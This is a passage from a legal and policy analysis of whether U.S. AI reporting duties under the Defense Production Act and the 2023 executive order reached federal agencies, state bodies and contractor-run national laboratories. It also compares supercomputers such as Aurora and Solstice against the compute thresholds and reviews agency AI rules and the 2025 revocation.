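The statute is a poor explanation for why BIS left federal agencies out of its 2024 proposal, because BIS's broad definition shows that it evidently believed it could survey other federal bodies. The proposed section 702.7 would have joined the part of the regulations that contained this definition. Instead of relying on it, BIS placed the new duty on "covered U.S. persons" and defined them without mentioning the federal government. BIS was most likely following the President's instruction, which was about companies and others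 outside the government. The statute would have mattered only if BIS had tried to include agencies, because a reluctant department could then have argued that section 705 did not apply to it.

### A President does not need a subpoena

A private company can refuse to answer the President unless a law requires it to answer, as Section 705 does. A department is in a different position because the President can dismiss its head. Under the Constitution, the President may also require the principal officer of each executive department to give a written opinion on any subject relating to that officer's duties.

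The Secretary of Commerce has no such authority over the Secretary of Defense, so if President Biden had wanted the Pentagon to report its clusters, he would have had little reason to go through Commerce. He could have told the Pentagon directly, as he did elsewhere in the order when, for example, he required the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security to report on trials of AI for cyber defense.

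Enforcement between departments would also have been awkward. If the Energy Department had ignored a subpoena from BIS, the President would have had to ask a court under section 705 for an order against his own subordinates. The next section of the Act in the U.S. Code gives the Attorney General supervision and control of all DPA litigation, so one official would have been responsible for both sides. A fine would have moved money from one federal account to another. The court might also have doubted that the two sides were genuine opponents, which federal courts require before they decide a case.

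These are good reasons not to punish an agency, but they do not justify exempting it from a reporting duty. In 1950, Congress counted agencies as persons but exempted them from punishment. President Biden could have done something similar by directing agencies to answer BIS's questions without setting a formal penalty. His control over the departments therefore made a duty under section 705 unnecessary for them, but it does not show that such a duty was impossible.

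The argument is also weaker for some federal bodies than for others. The order excluded independent regulatory agencies from its definition of an agency because presidents have traditionally had less control over them. The President does not command Congress or the courts. None of these bodies seemed likely to spend tens of millions of dollars training a model, so the gap was theoretical.

### An Act about industry

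Another possible reason is the purpose of the DPA. The Act defines the "domestic industrial base" as "domestic sources" that can supply the national defense, and a domestic source is a "business concern". Congress's statement of policy says federal agencies responsible for defense acquisition "should continuously assess" whether this base can meet the country's needs. On this view, agencies study industry and do not need to be studied themselves.

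The Bureau of Industry and Security's first reason for requiring the reports was to learn whether defense suppliers could obtain models "produced by U.S. companies". The government does not need reports to learn whether it can obtain models it already owns.

Section 705 might seem to confirm that the duties did not reach federal agencies, because officials may use it only if "no adequate and authoritative data are available from any Federal or other responsible agency". This condition presupposes that officials can get data from other agencies by asking, so one could conclude that the power exists for everyone else.

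The requirement to check agencies' files before demanding information does not imply that agencies themselves are exempt from such demands. The same condition appeared in the Act of 1950, when the definition of a person still included federal agencies, so Congress saw no contradiction between the two. The condition prevents the government from asking a company for facts that it already has. If the Energy Department held good data on a company's cluster, BIS would have had to consider using those data before sending the company a questionnaire. The condition does not address whether the Energy Department must report a cluster of its own.

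The purpose of the DPA explains why BIS began with industry, but it does not fully justify excluding federal agencies. BIS surveys already included universities, so they were not limited to business concerns. The government-owned plants mentioned in the Act are also part of the country's productive capacity. And BIS's questions about biological weapons and the theft of model weights are just as important when the government owns the model.

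### Who was training large models

The simplest practical explanation is that agencies had nothing to report. All known models near or above the general threshold belonged to private companies, and BIS described every organisation that might exceed its thresholds as a technology company.

The federal government had fewer specialised staff and less experience in training large models than commercial developers did, and it could buy access to a commercial model instead of training its own. Cost does not explain the absence of federal models, because the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for hardware is a small sum for the Defense Department.

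The lack of any publicly known agency model above the general threshold is the weakest of the possible reasons for legally excluding agencies. When President Biden signed the order, no publicly known company model had crossed that threshold either, so the same reasoning would have exempted companies as well.

Public estimates may also miss the most important cases, since Epoch AI would have little chance of finding a classified model that an intelligence agency trained for its own use. There is no public evidence that such a model existed above the threshold, but such evidence would be unlikely even if one did. As for clusters, the government had long bought very large computers, although contractors run many of them. What agencies did in practice probably explains why so few people asked about them, rather than why the texts left them out.

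### Universities, non-profits and state bodies

The reporting duties extended beyond the private sector. A public university with a large enough cluster had to report it under the order's terms, and a non-profit research centre would have had to report both models and clusters under the proposed rule. Both documents distinguished the federal government from everyone else, though the exact boundary differed between them.

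The table below gives the most likely reading of each text. For the order, it shows whom the President told Commerce to cover, because nobody had to report until Commerce acted.

| | Section 705 of the DPA | The order: models | The order: clusters | The proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial company | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered, if organised under U.S. law |
| Individual | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered, if a citizen, permanent resident or in the U.S. |
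| Private non-profit organisation | Covered | Uncertain | Covered | Covered |
| State university | Covered | Probably not | Covered | Very probably covered |
| Other state or local agency | Covered | Not covered | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Federal agency | Probably not, despite BIS's survey rules | Not covered | Probably not | Probably not |

Coverage is least certain for state bodies. The statute plainly covers them. BIS's definition of a "company" repeats most of the statute's list almost word for word, from "corporation" to "legal successor or representative thereof", but stops just before the words about state and local governments. BIS must have had the statutory text in front of it, so the omission looks deliberate.

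But the omission may have had little effect, because the duty applied to covered U.S. persons, not only to companies. That term included any entity organised under the laws of "any jurisdiction within the United States", such as a state. A state university easily fits this description, and BIS separately gave academic institutions as an example of a company. A state transport department is a harder case. It exists under state law, but so does the whole state government, and the presumption in *Stevens* would count against treating a state as an "entity" unless BIS had clearly said so.

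Other parts of the proposal suggest that BIS was not thinking about state governments. BIS declared that the rule had no federalism implications, meaning it would not substantially affect the states or their relationship with the federal government. It defined small governmental jurisdictions, such as towns and school districts with fewer than 50,000 people, only because the law on small organisations required it to consider them, and it then discussed companies alone.

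Including state bodies would have raised two legal problems. Congress dropped the exemption from punishment in 1992, so as the statute is written, a state agency that wilfully refused to report could face the same fine as a company. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not order state officials to run a federal programme, but it did not decide whether Congress may require them simply to supply information. BIS could have avoided both problems by naming state universities and leaving other state bodies out.

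The Naval Postgraduate School in California teaches and does research much as a state university does, so the words "academic institutions" could literally describe it, but it is also part of the Navy. If the school had bought a very large cluster, the sensible reading is that the Navy would not have had to notify BIS, whereas the University of California would have had to report an identical cluster.

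### Whether the government should report on itself

The President's power to ask a department about its models is useful only if he asks, and he may prefer not to know, or not to have a record of knowing. If he does not ask, Congress and the public gain nothing from the power. A standing duty to report works even when senior officials are not paying attention, which is the reason for requiring quarterly notices instead of relying on occasional questions.

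No prominent person or group is known to have made this objection, even in comments on the proposed rule. Most critics of the order wanted the government to demand less from companies and most supporters wanted it to demand more, but neither side's campaign covered agencies.

One argument for leaving federal agencies out is that secrecy rules and the chain of command already govern their systems. An agency that trained a model for intelligence work would be subject to classification rules, security inspections and superiors who could stop the project. The executive branch must also keep the congressional intelligence committees informed about intelligence activities. Sending details of the same project to the Commerce Department would create a new target for spies. No official seems to have made this argument in public, but it is consistent with the order's exemption of national security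 systems from NIST's guidelines on red-team tests.

The reply is more persuasive about where the information should go than about whether anyone should have to provide it. Secrecy rules control who may learn about a model, but they do not ensure that anyone has tested it for dangerous capabilities. Superiors may share their agency's enthusiasm for a project. Like a company, an agency has a stronger reason to test carefully when it must report to someone outside its own chain of command.

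However, adding agencies to BIS's scheme would not have resolved the objection, because BIS treated reports as confidential. Commerce would have learned about the Pentagon's models, but Congress and the public would not have. Informing them would have taken a different measure, such as a statute requiring agencies to report large models to Congress, with a classified annex for secret ones.

Some information about federal projects would have reached BIS even under the proposed rule. If an agency had paid a company to train a very large model, the company would have had to report the training run because it was the one conducting it. If an agency had rented a commercial cluster, the cloud provider would have had to report acquiring or building that cluster, whoever its customers were. The rule would have missed the model only if the agency's own staff had trained it, whether on agency machines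 or rented ones.

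## National laboratories run by contractors: a test of the line

At most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, the people who would train a model work for a contractor rather than the government. The department owns these sites and pays a contractor to run each one. UT-Battelle, a non-profit founded by the University of Tennessee and the research organisation Battelle, runs Oak Ridge in Tennessee. UChicago Argonne runs Argonne in Illinois, and Lawrence Livermore National Security runs Livermore in California. Federal employees run only one of the seventeen laboratories, the National Energy Technology Laboratory.

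Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore house Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, the largest supercomputers the federal government is publicly known to own. The Energy Department probably would not have had to report them. It is less clear whether its contractors would have, because the proposed rule does not mention national laboratories.

### Whether a contractor "possesses" a federal machine

UT-Battelle clearly fits the definition of a covered U.S. person. It is a company organised under state law, and BIS had written that a company need not seek a profit and could be a research centre. The government controls UT-Battelle through a contract, and the President cannot give it orders as he can a department.

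The Energy Department's glossary of directives supports this view. Its entry *Person* covers corporations "including operations of government-owned contractor-operated facilities". It also lists state, tribal and local governments, but not federal agencies. The department thus groups its laboratory contractors with non-federal bodies. The entry did not bind BIS, which was applying a different statute, so it shows only how the department classifies its contractors.

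The Supreme Court has considered the same combination of private operator and federal property in tax cases. In *United States v. Boyd* (1964), Tennessee taxed Union Carbide, then a contractor at Oak Ridge, on its use of government property there. The Court upheld the tax because the company used the property in its own business for profit. That reasoning fits a non-profit like UT-Battelle less well. But in *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), which concerned contractors at Los Alamos and Sandia, the Court held that a contractor shares the government's immunity from state tax only if the two cannot realistically be viewed as separate. UT-Battelle has its own board, staff and legal identity, so it probably would not share that immunity.

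The first argument against coverage is that the government owns the equipment. Under the department's usual contract terms, title to equipment that a laboratory contractor buys at public expense passes directly from the seller to the government. The department also approves the laboratory's work and pays its costs. On this view, UT-Battelle holds Frontier only on the government's behalf. It would also be odd if a federal computer became reportable merely because the department had hired someone to run it, when an identical machine at the government-run National Energy Technology Laboratory would not have been.

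However, the proposed rule applied to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large cluster, so ownership is not decisive. BIS evidently distinguished ownership from possession, since it asked about them separately for model weights. An organisation possesses a computer in the ordinary sense if it controls access to the computer, schedules its work and employs the people who maintain it.

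Contractors also do much of the acquiring. Lawrence Livermore National Security issued a request for information in its own name, asking suppliers about technology that might be available in 2029 or 2030 for a future computing centre. The centre would serve a programme of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The contractor was looking for the machine on the government's behalf, but the rule did not expressly limit the reporting duty to persons acquiring a cluster for their own use.

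The text therefore probably covers the contractor. But the contractor might have had nothing to report about the three existing supercomputers, because all of them were in place by the end of 2024 and the rule may not have covered clusters that already existed. If the department had later replaced UT-Battelle, the new contractor would have come into possession of Oak Ridge's machines. Under the same wording, it might have had to report any that exceeded the threshold, even though the machines had not changed.

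### Whose training run it would have been

The rule for models applied to whoever was "conducting" a training run, so the case for covering the contractor is somewhat stronger. UChicago Argonne employs Argonne's researchers. If they trained a large model, the contractor would choose the data, run the software and keep the results, even if the Energy Department had asked for the model.

An ordinary company would have had to report work it did for a government customer. To exempt a laboratory contractor, BIS would have needed a reason to treat work at a government site differently. The most obvious reason, government control, may not separate the two cases, because a defense contractor may also follow detailed federal instructions while remaining responsible for what it does.

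The laboratories also let outside scientists apply for time on their computers. If a team from a state university trained a large model on Aurora, it would make most sense to treat the university as conducting the run and Argonne as providing the machine. If laboratory and university staff trained a model together, each institution could have assumed that the other would notify BIS. The proposed rule had no procedure for joint reports.

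### Why the question stayed open

BIS probably did not have the laboratories in mind. In the Federal Register, it said the industry code for computing infrastructure providers best fit the businesses the rule might affect, and it described all those likely to exceed the thresholds as technology companies. UT-Battelle is not a technology company in any usual sense. These descriptions are evidence of what BIS expected, but they do not create an exemption.

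BIS's general survey rules leave this question open too. They also cover federal agencies, so BIS could have sent Oak Ridge a questionnaire without deciding whether the recipient was UT-Battelle or the department.

Under section 705, BIS would also have had to check the Energy Department's data before asking UT-Battelle about Frontier. The department knows where its supercomputers are and how fast they run, and it publishes much of this information. It might not have records of every safety test, so BIS would have had a better reason to question UT-Battelle about a training run.

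El Capitan does classified work on nuclear weapons, and the rule had no procedure for secret information, which would have been a problem for Livermore's contractor. The contractor could safely have reported that the machine exists, since the government has announced it, but not the details of a classified model.

BIS could have settled whether contractor-operated laboratories had to report by adding a sentence that named or excluded them. It never issued a final rule, so neither BIS nor a court had to decide.

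### Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan against the threshold

Supercomputer rankings are a poor guide to whether these machines would have been reportable. The Top500 list ranks computers by their measured speed on a problem that uses 64-bit numbers. AI training doesn't need that much precision, and these machines are much faster at the lower precisions that AI developers use. According to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*, El Capitan ranked second in November 2026 at 1.809 exaflops, or 1.809 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, followed by Frontier and Aurora. That 64-bit speed is less than a fiftieth of the reporting threshold of 10²⁰.

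A better comparison multiplies the number of processors in each machine by the manufacturer's rated top speed for one processor, without sparsity. AMD rates the MI250X processor in Frontier at about 383 trillion operations per second for both 16-bit numbers and 8-bit integers. Its newer MI300A, in El Capitan, reaches about 981 trillion at 16 bits and 1,961 trillion at 8 bits. Intel's Max 1550, in Aurora, reaches about 839 trillion and 1,678 trillion. The processor counts below are approximate.

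| Machine | Processors | 16-bit speed (operations per second) | 8-bit speed (operations per second) | 8-bit speed as a share of 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 38,000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 15% |
| El Capitan | 44,500 | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.7 × 10¹⁹ | 87% |
| Aurora | 63,700 | 5.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.07 × 10²⁰ | 107% |

All three are well below the threshold at 16 bits. Only Aurora crosses it at 8 bits, and it is doubtful that this would have counted. Aurora would fall back below the threshold if its processors ran 7 per cent under their rated speed. Its 8-bit mode also handles only integers. The threshold counted integer operations, but it referred to a machine's maximum speed "for AI training". Developers use 8-bit integers mostly to run finished models, so Aurora's 16-bit speed is a better measure of its training capacity.

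The network condition in the proposed rule would probably have excluded all three anyway. They all use HPE's Slingshot network, which has links of 200 gigabits per second. That exceeds the 100 gigabits in the order but not the 300 in the proposed rule.

The proposed rule did not explain how to measure network speed, but the speed of a single link is a more sensible test than the combined speed of a computer's links. Each computer in Frontier or El Capitan has four links, totaling 800 gigabits per second, and each one in Aurora has eight, totaling 1,600. A lawyer could have argued that these totals counted, but then raising the limit from 100 to 300 gigabits per second would have excluded almost no modern AI cluster.

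Aurora was the only one of the three that was plausibly reportable, and only under the order's original terms. It would not have been reportable under the proposed rule if BIS measured links one at a time.

### The systems announced since 2025

After President Trump revoked the order, the Department of Energy planned much larger federal machines. In October 2025, its *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* described two systems for Argonne. Solstice would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and Equinox 10,000. Both became part of the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI that Trump launched by executive order the following month.

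Solstice would leave no room for argument about precision. A Blackwell chip performs at least 2.25 quadrillion (2.25 × 10¹⁵) operations per second at 16 bits without sparsity, so the calculation is:

100,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ = 2.25 × 10²⁰ operations per second

That is more than twice the threshold, and the 8-bit speed is double the 16-bit speed. About 44,000 chips would reach the threshold at 16 bits. Nvidia's networks for such systems also normally have links of at least 400 gigabits per second, which would meet the proposed rule's condition.

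The advertised figure is far higher. DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer* repeats Nvidia's claim that the two systems together will deliver 2,200 exaflops, or 22 times the threshold. That is 20 quadrillion operations per second for each of the 110,000 chips, which matches Nvidia's rating for 4-bit numbers with sparsity. The proposed rule excluded sparsity, and this would halve the figure, but it did not exclude 4-bit arithmetic. At 10 quadrillion operations per second per chip, Equinox would reach exactly 10²⁰ and fall outside the rule, which required more than that. At 16 bits it would reach less than a quarter of the threshold.

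Neither system appears to have been running in November 2026. NVIDIA (2025) had expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026, and ITPro's *US Department of Energy's supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* reported no date for Solstice. Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems*, an undated web page, describes both as "in the planning stages". When Lux, a smaller machine, opened at Oak Ridge in November 2026, TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* called it the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, which implies that Equinox was late.

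The financing of the larger project was also unsettled. In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities how they might help build and fund a centre with about 100,000 chips. Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*, reports that Nvidia had agreed to supply chips as an anchor partner. According to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026), Argonne wanted at least $6 billion of private investment in the first 18 months and hoped to largely avoid using taxpayers' money. The site and the number of chips suggest that the centre is Solstice in a new form, although neither article makes the connection.

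Lux has more than 4,000 AMD chips and a peak of 20 exaflops at 8 bits, a fifth of the reporting threshold, although its links of 400 gigabits per second would have met the network condition. Oak Ridge runs the machine, and AMD paid part of the cost. The Vanguard USA reports that about half of Lux's 3.5 million annual node-hours (a node-hour is one hour on one of its roughly 500 computers) will be available to AMD. If Lux were five or six times larger, UT-Battelle would possess it by operating it, but AMD might also have acquired an interest by paying part of the cost. The proposed rule did not specify whether one report would have been enough.

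The National Nuclear Security Administration, or NNSA (2026), has announced two more machines for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. Oak Ridge expects to receive another, Discovery, in 2028.

### Whether a federal model has passed 10²⁶ operations

No federal model is publicly known to have passed 10²⁶ operations.

The existing laboratory machines could have trained a model at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, even though none of them clearly counted as a reportable cluster. At 40 per cent of its 16-bit speed, Aurora would need about 54 days to perform that many operations, El Capitan about 66 and Frontier about 200. But the run would take up the whole machine, which many other scientific projects are waiting to use. Allocations on Lux are also tight. If the Genesis Mission used its entire yearly share of Lux on one model,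 at the same efficiency, it would reach only about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold. The mission has 297 projects in its first year, though not all of them use Lux.

The projects on Lux also have little need for a giant general-purpose model. One, which AMD calls a "foundation model factory", makes models for materials research and manufacturing, such as the design of 3D-printed alloys. Others concern fusion power plants and river forecasts. Specialised models like these usually need much less computing power than a leading chatbot.

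A biological model could have crossed the order's lower threshold of 10²³ operations much more easily. Aurora could perform that many in under an hour and a half at 40 per cent of its 16-bit speed. The order applied its duty on models to "companies", and UT-Battelle and the other laboratory contractors are companies in the ordinary sense, more clearly than a state university is. A contractor whose laboratory had trained a large model on protein or DNA sequences would have had trouble arguing that the wording excluded it. BIS does not appear to have issued the separate survey it planned for such models.

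Solstice would make a training run of 10²⁶ operations practical, since it could complete one in about 13 days at 40 per cent of its 16-bit speed. DBTA reports that scientists are meant to use the two Argonne systems to train "new frontier models". If Argonne built Solstice and the proposed rule were in force, the status of laboratory contractors would matter in practice.

### Machines that an agency rents

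If a company owned a cluster and an agency only rented time on it, the proposed rule would have made the company the reporting party. This arrangement is becoming more common. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that technology companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium in October 2026. A laboratory that spends such credits uses the company's machines. Argonne could be in the same position if private investors own its planned centre and the laboratory reserves time on it. Lockwood guesses that Oracle will run Equinox as a cloud region inside Argonne's data centre. If so, Oracle might possess the cluster even though it is on a federal site. BIS would then have learned that the cluster existed, but not necessarily that a federal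 agency was using it.

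## What federal agencies had to report instead

President Biden could order federal departments to hand over information without relying on the Defense Production Act, and he did so several times. None of his public instructions required an agency to report a model because of its training compute or a cluster because of its speed. Most concerned what agencies used AI for, such as deciding who should receive a benefit. Agencies had to report using AI even when the model was far smaller than those companies had to report building.

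### Instructions in the order itself

Section 10.1 of the order put the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the President, in charge of rules for agencies' use of AI. OMB had 150 days to issue guidance. It also had to instruct agencies every year on how to report and publish inventories of their "use cases", the tasks for which they used AI. President Trump had already required these inventories in an order of December 2020, and Congress had since put them into the Advancing American AI Act.

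Section 10.1 did not apply to AI in national security systems. Section 4.8 called for a separate memorandum on those systems and on military and intelligence uses.

Section 5.2 of the order came closest to requiring agencies to report their computing clusters. It set up a pilot programme to give researchers access to computing power and data. The director of the National Science Foundation chose which agencies would take part. Each had 45 days, until 14 December 2023, to send the foundation a report on the resources it could contribute, including their technical specifications and availability. An agency might well have listed a supercomputer, but the report was due only once and had no size threshold. It also covered only what the agency could share, so a machine reserved for secret work would not have appeared.

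Under the same section, the Secretary of Energy had to expand partnerships that would use the department's computers to build foundation models for science, energy and national security. This instruction did not require reports on the models' size, security or test results.

### The inventory of AI uses

The Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, set the main rules for civilian agencies. It applied to nearly the whole executive branch, including the independent regulators that the order had only encouraged to take part.

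Each agency had to list its AI uses at least once a year, send the list to OMB and post a public version on its website. From 2024 it also had to identify the uses that could affect people's safety or rights, and explain the risks and how it managed them. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to list their uses one by one. For unlisted uses that M-24-10 still covered, agencies had to publish each year how many there were, how many affected rights or safety, and whether those uses complied with the required safeguards.

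Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply these safeguards or stop using the AI. They had to assess its benefits and risks, test it in realistic conditions, have someone outside the development team review it, and monitor it afterwards. The assessment also had to document where the training data came from. If the AI affected people's rights, the agency had to check for discrimination and give people a way to appeal. OMB could ask for the records. M-24-10 was stricter on testing and withdrawal than the company duties, which did not require developers to run tests or withdraw a model that failed.

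The safeguards did not apply to intelligence agencies. Any other agency could waive a safeguard if its own Chief AI Officer, a post that M-24-10 required, found in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer had to inform OMB within 30 days, and the agency normally had to publish a summary, which gave outsiders a chance to object. OMB could extend the deadline for adopting the safeguards by up to a year.

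Every agency also had 180 days to publish a plan for complying with M-24-10, and had to publish a new one every two years until 2036, unless it neither used nor expected to use AI covered by the memorandum. The Small Business Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) is an example. These plans describe how an agency manages AI and are not registers of its models.

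### Research, laboratories and model weights

M-24-10 excluded AI in national security systems and AI used for basic or applied research, unless the research was meant to produce a particular application for the agency. The research exclusion matters more for very large models, because an agency may train one before it knows how it will use the model. If a civilian agency had trained an exploratory model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the order's threshold for companies, M-24-10 would not have required it to report anything. If the agency had later used the model to process benefit claims, it would have had to list that use in its inventory, but not the amount of compute.

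M-24-10's definition of AI covered systems regardless of how many parameters they had or how much data they were trained on. This makes sense for rules about use, since a small model that wrongly rejects benefit claims can do a lot of harm. However, some risks arise before any agency uses a model, because someone can steal its weights or discover that it helps with biological weapons.

M-24-10 and the order both defined an agency using a statute that excludes government-owned facilities run by contractors. Oak Ridge, a national laboratory run by a contractor, was therefore not an agency. M-24-10 did cover AI that others developed or used on an agency's behalf, so the Energy Department might have had to list a laboratory's model if the department relied on it in its own work. But much of the laboratories' work is research. If BIS had treated the contractors as part of the government and left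 them out of its proposed rule, a very large research model could have fallen under neither M-24-10 nor the BIS rule. This is a practical reason to read the proposed rule as including contractors.

Agency and company duties differed most on model weights. Companies had to tell the government how they protected their weights, while agencies had to publish theirs as open-source software if the model was custom-made and in active use. This rule had broad exceptions, including for legal restrictions, contracts and identifiable risks to national security or public safety. An agency with a dangerous model could therefore have kept the weights secret, and in many cases would have had to, but M-24-10 did not require it to report who held them or how it guarded them.

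### Military and intelligence uses

President Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. Its rules on the use of AI applied to all intelligence agencies. They also applied to other agencies, except the Executive Office of the President, when those agencies used AI in a national security system.

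The White House set out the detailed rules in a separate document published the same day, *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It prohibited some uses of AI and required extra safeguards for others, which it classed as "high-impact". According to DataGuidance, the safeguards included a risk assessment, realistic tests, operator training and human oversight of decisions. A White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), described the guidance as the first of its kind for national security and as a complement to OMB's rules for other work.

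Agencies had to inventory their high-impact uses and systems each year, and update their own heads and the President's national security adviser on the inventory. NSM-25 did not require them to publish it. They could waive the safeguards under procedures they set up themselves. A large model would have appeared in the inventory only if an agency put it to a high-impact use.

NSM-25 dealt with development more directly than M-24-10 did. Four of its provisions come close to the company duties:

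- Any agency that conducted or funded safety tests of AI systems had to share the results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules.
- Agencies that developed dual-use foundation models for public release, trained substantially on biological or chemical data, had to follow the institute's safety guidance where feasible.
- The Defense Department, the Energy Department (including its national laboratories) and the intelligence agencies had to consider the needs of large-scale AI when they planned computing facilities.
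- Several departments had to report to the President every year, for at least five years, on everything they had done under NSM-25.

The duty to share safety tests is the closest match. Like the order's interim rule for companies, it applied only to tests that somebody had chosen to run. It was unclear whether the duty covered an agency's tests of a model built for its own use. The words "all agencies" and "AI systems" are broad enough to include them, but NSM-25 states that the institute was not responsible for evaluating AI for the government's national security purposes. An intelligence agency could have used that limit to argue for withholding its results. The argument is not very strong, because receiving a test result is different from conducting the evaluation.

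The President could have learned about a large new cluster from the annual reports, which had to cover the planning of computing facilities, among other tasks. But NSM-25 did not specify what agencies had to report about a facility or set a minimum size for facilities they had to mention. The first reports were due on 21 July 2025, six months after President Biden left office.

NSM-25 also has a classified annex, which could contain a duty to report training runs or clusters. The public text does not.

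### Company and agency duties compared

The table below compares the company duties in section 4.2 of the order with the public rules for agencies. The duty to share safety tests appears in both agency columns because it applied to civilian agencies too.

| | Companies | Civilian agencies | Military and intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Report current and planned training of models above the threshold | No report based on size | No report based on size |
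| Clusters | Report existence, location and computing power | One report on resources to share with researchers, from selected agencies | No report based on size; facilities might appear in annual reports to the President |
| Weight security | Report who owns and holds the weights and how they are protected | No report; publish custom-made weights in active use, with exceptions | Follow cybersecurity guidance; no separate report on weights |
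| Red-team results | Report results and any measures taken in response | Share safety tests with the AI Safety Institute from October 2024 | Share safety tests with the institute, subject to secrecy rules |
| Uses | No report | Publish an annual inventory | Keep an annual inventory of high-impact uses for agency heads and the national security adviser |

President Biden never publicly required federal agencies to report what he required companies to report. The agency rules were demanding in other ways, and an algorithm that decides benefit claims may matter more to an ordinary citizen than the size of a model. But an agency training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would not have had to tell anyone outside the agency.

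### Budgets, contracts and supercomputer rankings

Outsiders can learn about some federal clusters from other public records. The Energy Department's budget requests list its main supercomputer projects and their costs. Contract notices, such as Livermore's request to suppliers, can show the supplier, the price and sometimes the number of chips, often years before a machine is running.

These records are least informative about secret programs. The government publishes total intelligence spending, but not a breakdown that would reveal a single data centre. For rented computing power, the price of a general cloud contract also does not show whether the agency used it to train a model or store email.

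Supercomputer rankings depend on owners submitting their results, and nobody has to submit results for a secret machine. The rankings also understate a machine's speed at AI training.

A budget, a contract and a ranking might together show that a cluster exists and roughly how powerful it is, which was most of what companies had to report about their own clusters. These records contain very little information about models. An agency that already owns a large machine can train a model on it without a new contract or budget item, and none of the records would normally include red-team test results.

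### After the change of administration

Revoking the order in January 2025 did not immediately cancel M-24-10, an Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum that also rested on two statutes. President Trump told OMB to revise it, and on 3 April OMB replaced it with M-25-21. AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, now marks its copy of M-24-10 as defunct.

Under M-25-21, agencies still had to appoint Chief AI Officers and publish annual inventories, and national security systems remained exempt. OMB merged the safety and rights categories into one, "high-impact AI", and gave agencies a year to apply the safeguards. It dropped the separate requirements to check for discrimination and to let people opt out of AI decisions. The change made little difference for very large models, because M-25-21 did not require agencies to report training runs or clusters by size either.

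The status of NSM-25 is less clear. It fulfilled an instruction in the revoked order and borrowed the order's definitions, but it was a separate presidential document, so it did not lapse automatically. The order that revoked Executive Order 14110 also required the national security adviser to review all of President Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. The AI Safety Institute was supposed to receive agencies' safety tests, but in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new mission.

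A newer directive may have changed the rules again. In June 2026, Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a commercial source of compliance advice, told government suppliers to check their contracts for civil liberties and human rights terms that might need updating under a document it called NSPM 11. It described the document as "an enacted policy directive", warned of reduced civil liberties oversight, and advised suppliers to verify the wording and timetable with official sources. This is weak evidence of the directive's contents, and it does not establish whether President Trump revoked NSM-25, amended it or left it in force. The advice does not mention reports on the size of an agency's models or clusters.

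## The revocation of January 2025 and what companies must report since

As far as anyone outside the government can tell, no company owed a report under the order when President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. BIS had sent its survey a year earlier, and the quarterly notices were still only a proposal. The revocation ended the President's instruction to build a reporting scheme, along with the scheme's thresholds and definitions, but the statute behind it stayed in force. Large developers have since taken on new reporting duties, mostly from state governments, but nobody in the United States has to report a computing cluster because of its speed.

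### Executive Orders 14148 and 14179

The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Executive Order 14148, revoked 78 orders and memoranda on subjects from racial equity to offshore drilling. It lists the AI order in one line, gives no reason for revoking that order in particular, and does not mention the Defense Production Act (DPA) or the reports.

Revoking an order does not automatically cancel what agencies have already done under it. Section 3(b) of Executive Order 14148 therefore directed the heads of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, two White House bodies, to review those actions and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. Section 4(a) adds that nothing in the order impairs "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". That clause covers Commerce's power to survey industry, which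 comes from the DPA and a 2012 delegation.

Three days later President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which gave much the same task to other officials. Its review clause, quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, required the President's advisers on science, AI and national security to review "all policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that agencies had taken under the revoked order. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations noted that the policy behind the review was to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that obstructed that policy, as far as the law allowed.

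The same order called for an action plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan recommended that the government evaluate leading models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, but it did not bring back compulsory reports.

### The survey and the answers companies had given

BIS did not need to cancel the January 2024 survey, because it had issued the survey only once. The survey's legal basis, section 705 of the DPA and BIS's survey rules, remained in force after the revocation.

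In theory, a company that had wilfully ignored the survey could still have been prosecuted after the revocation. Under the U.S. Code, the end of a power under the DPA, or of an order issued under it, does not bar prosecution for an earlier offence. There is no sign that any company refused to answer or that the government considered prosecuting one.

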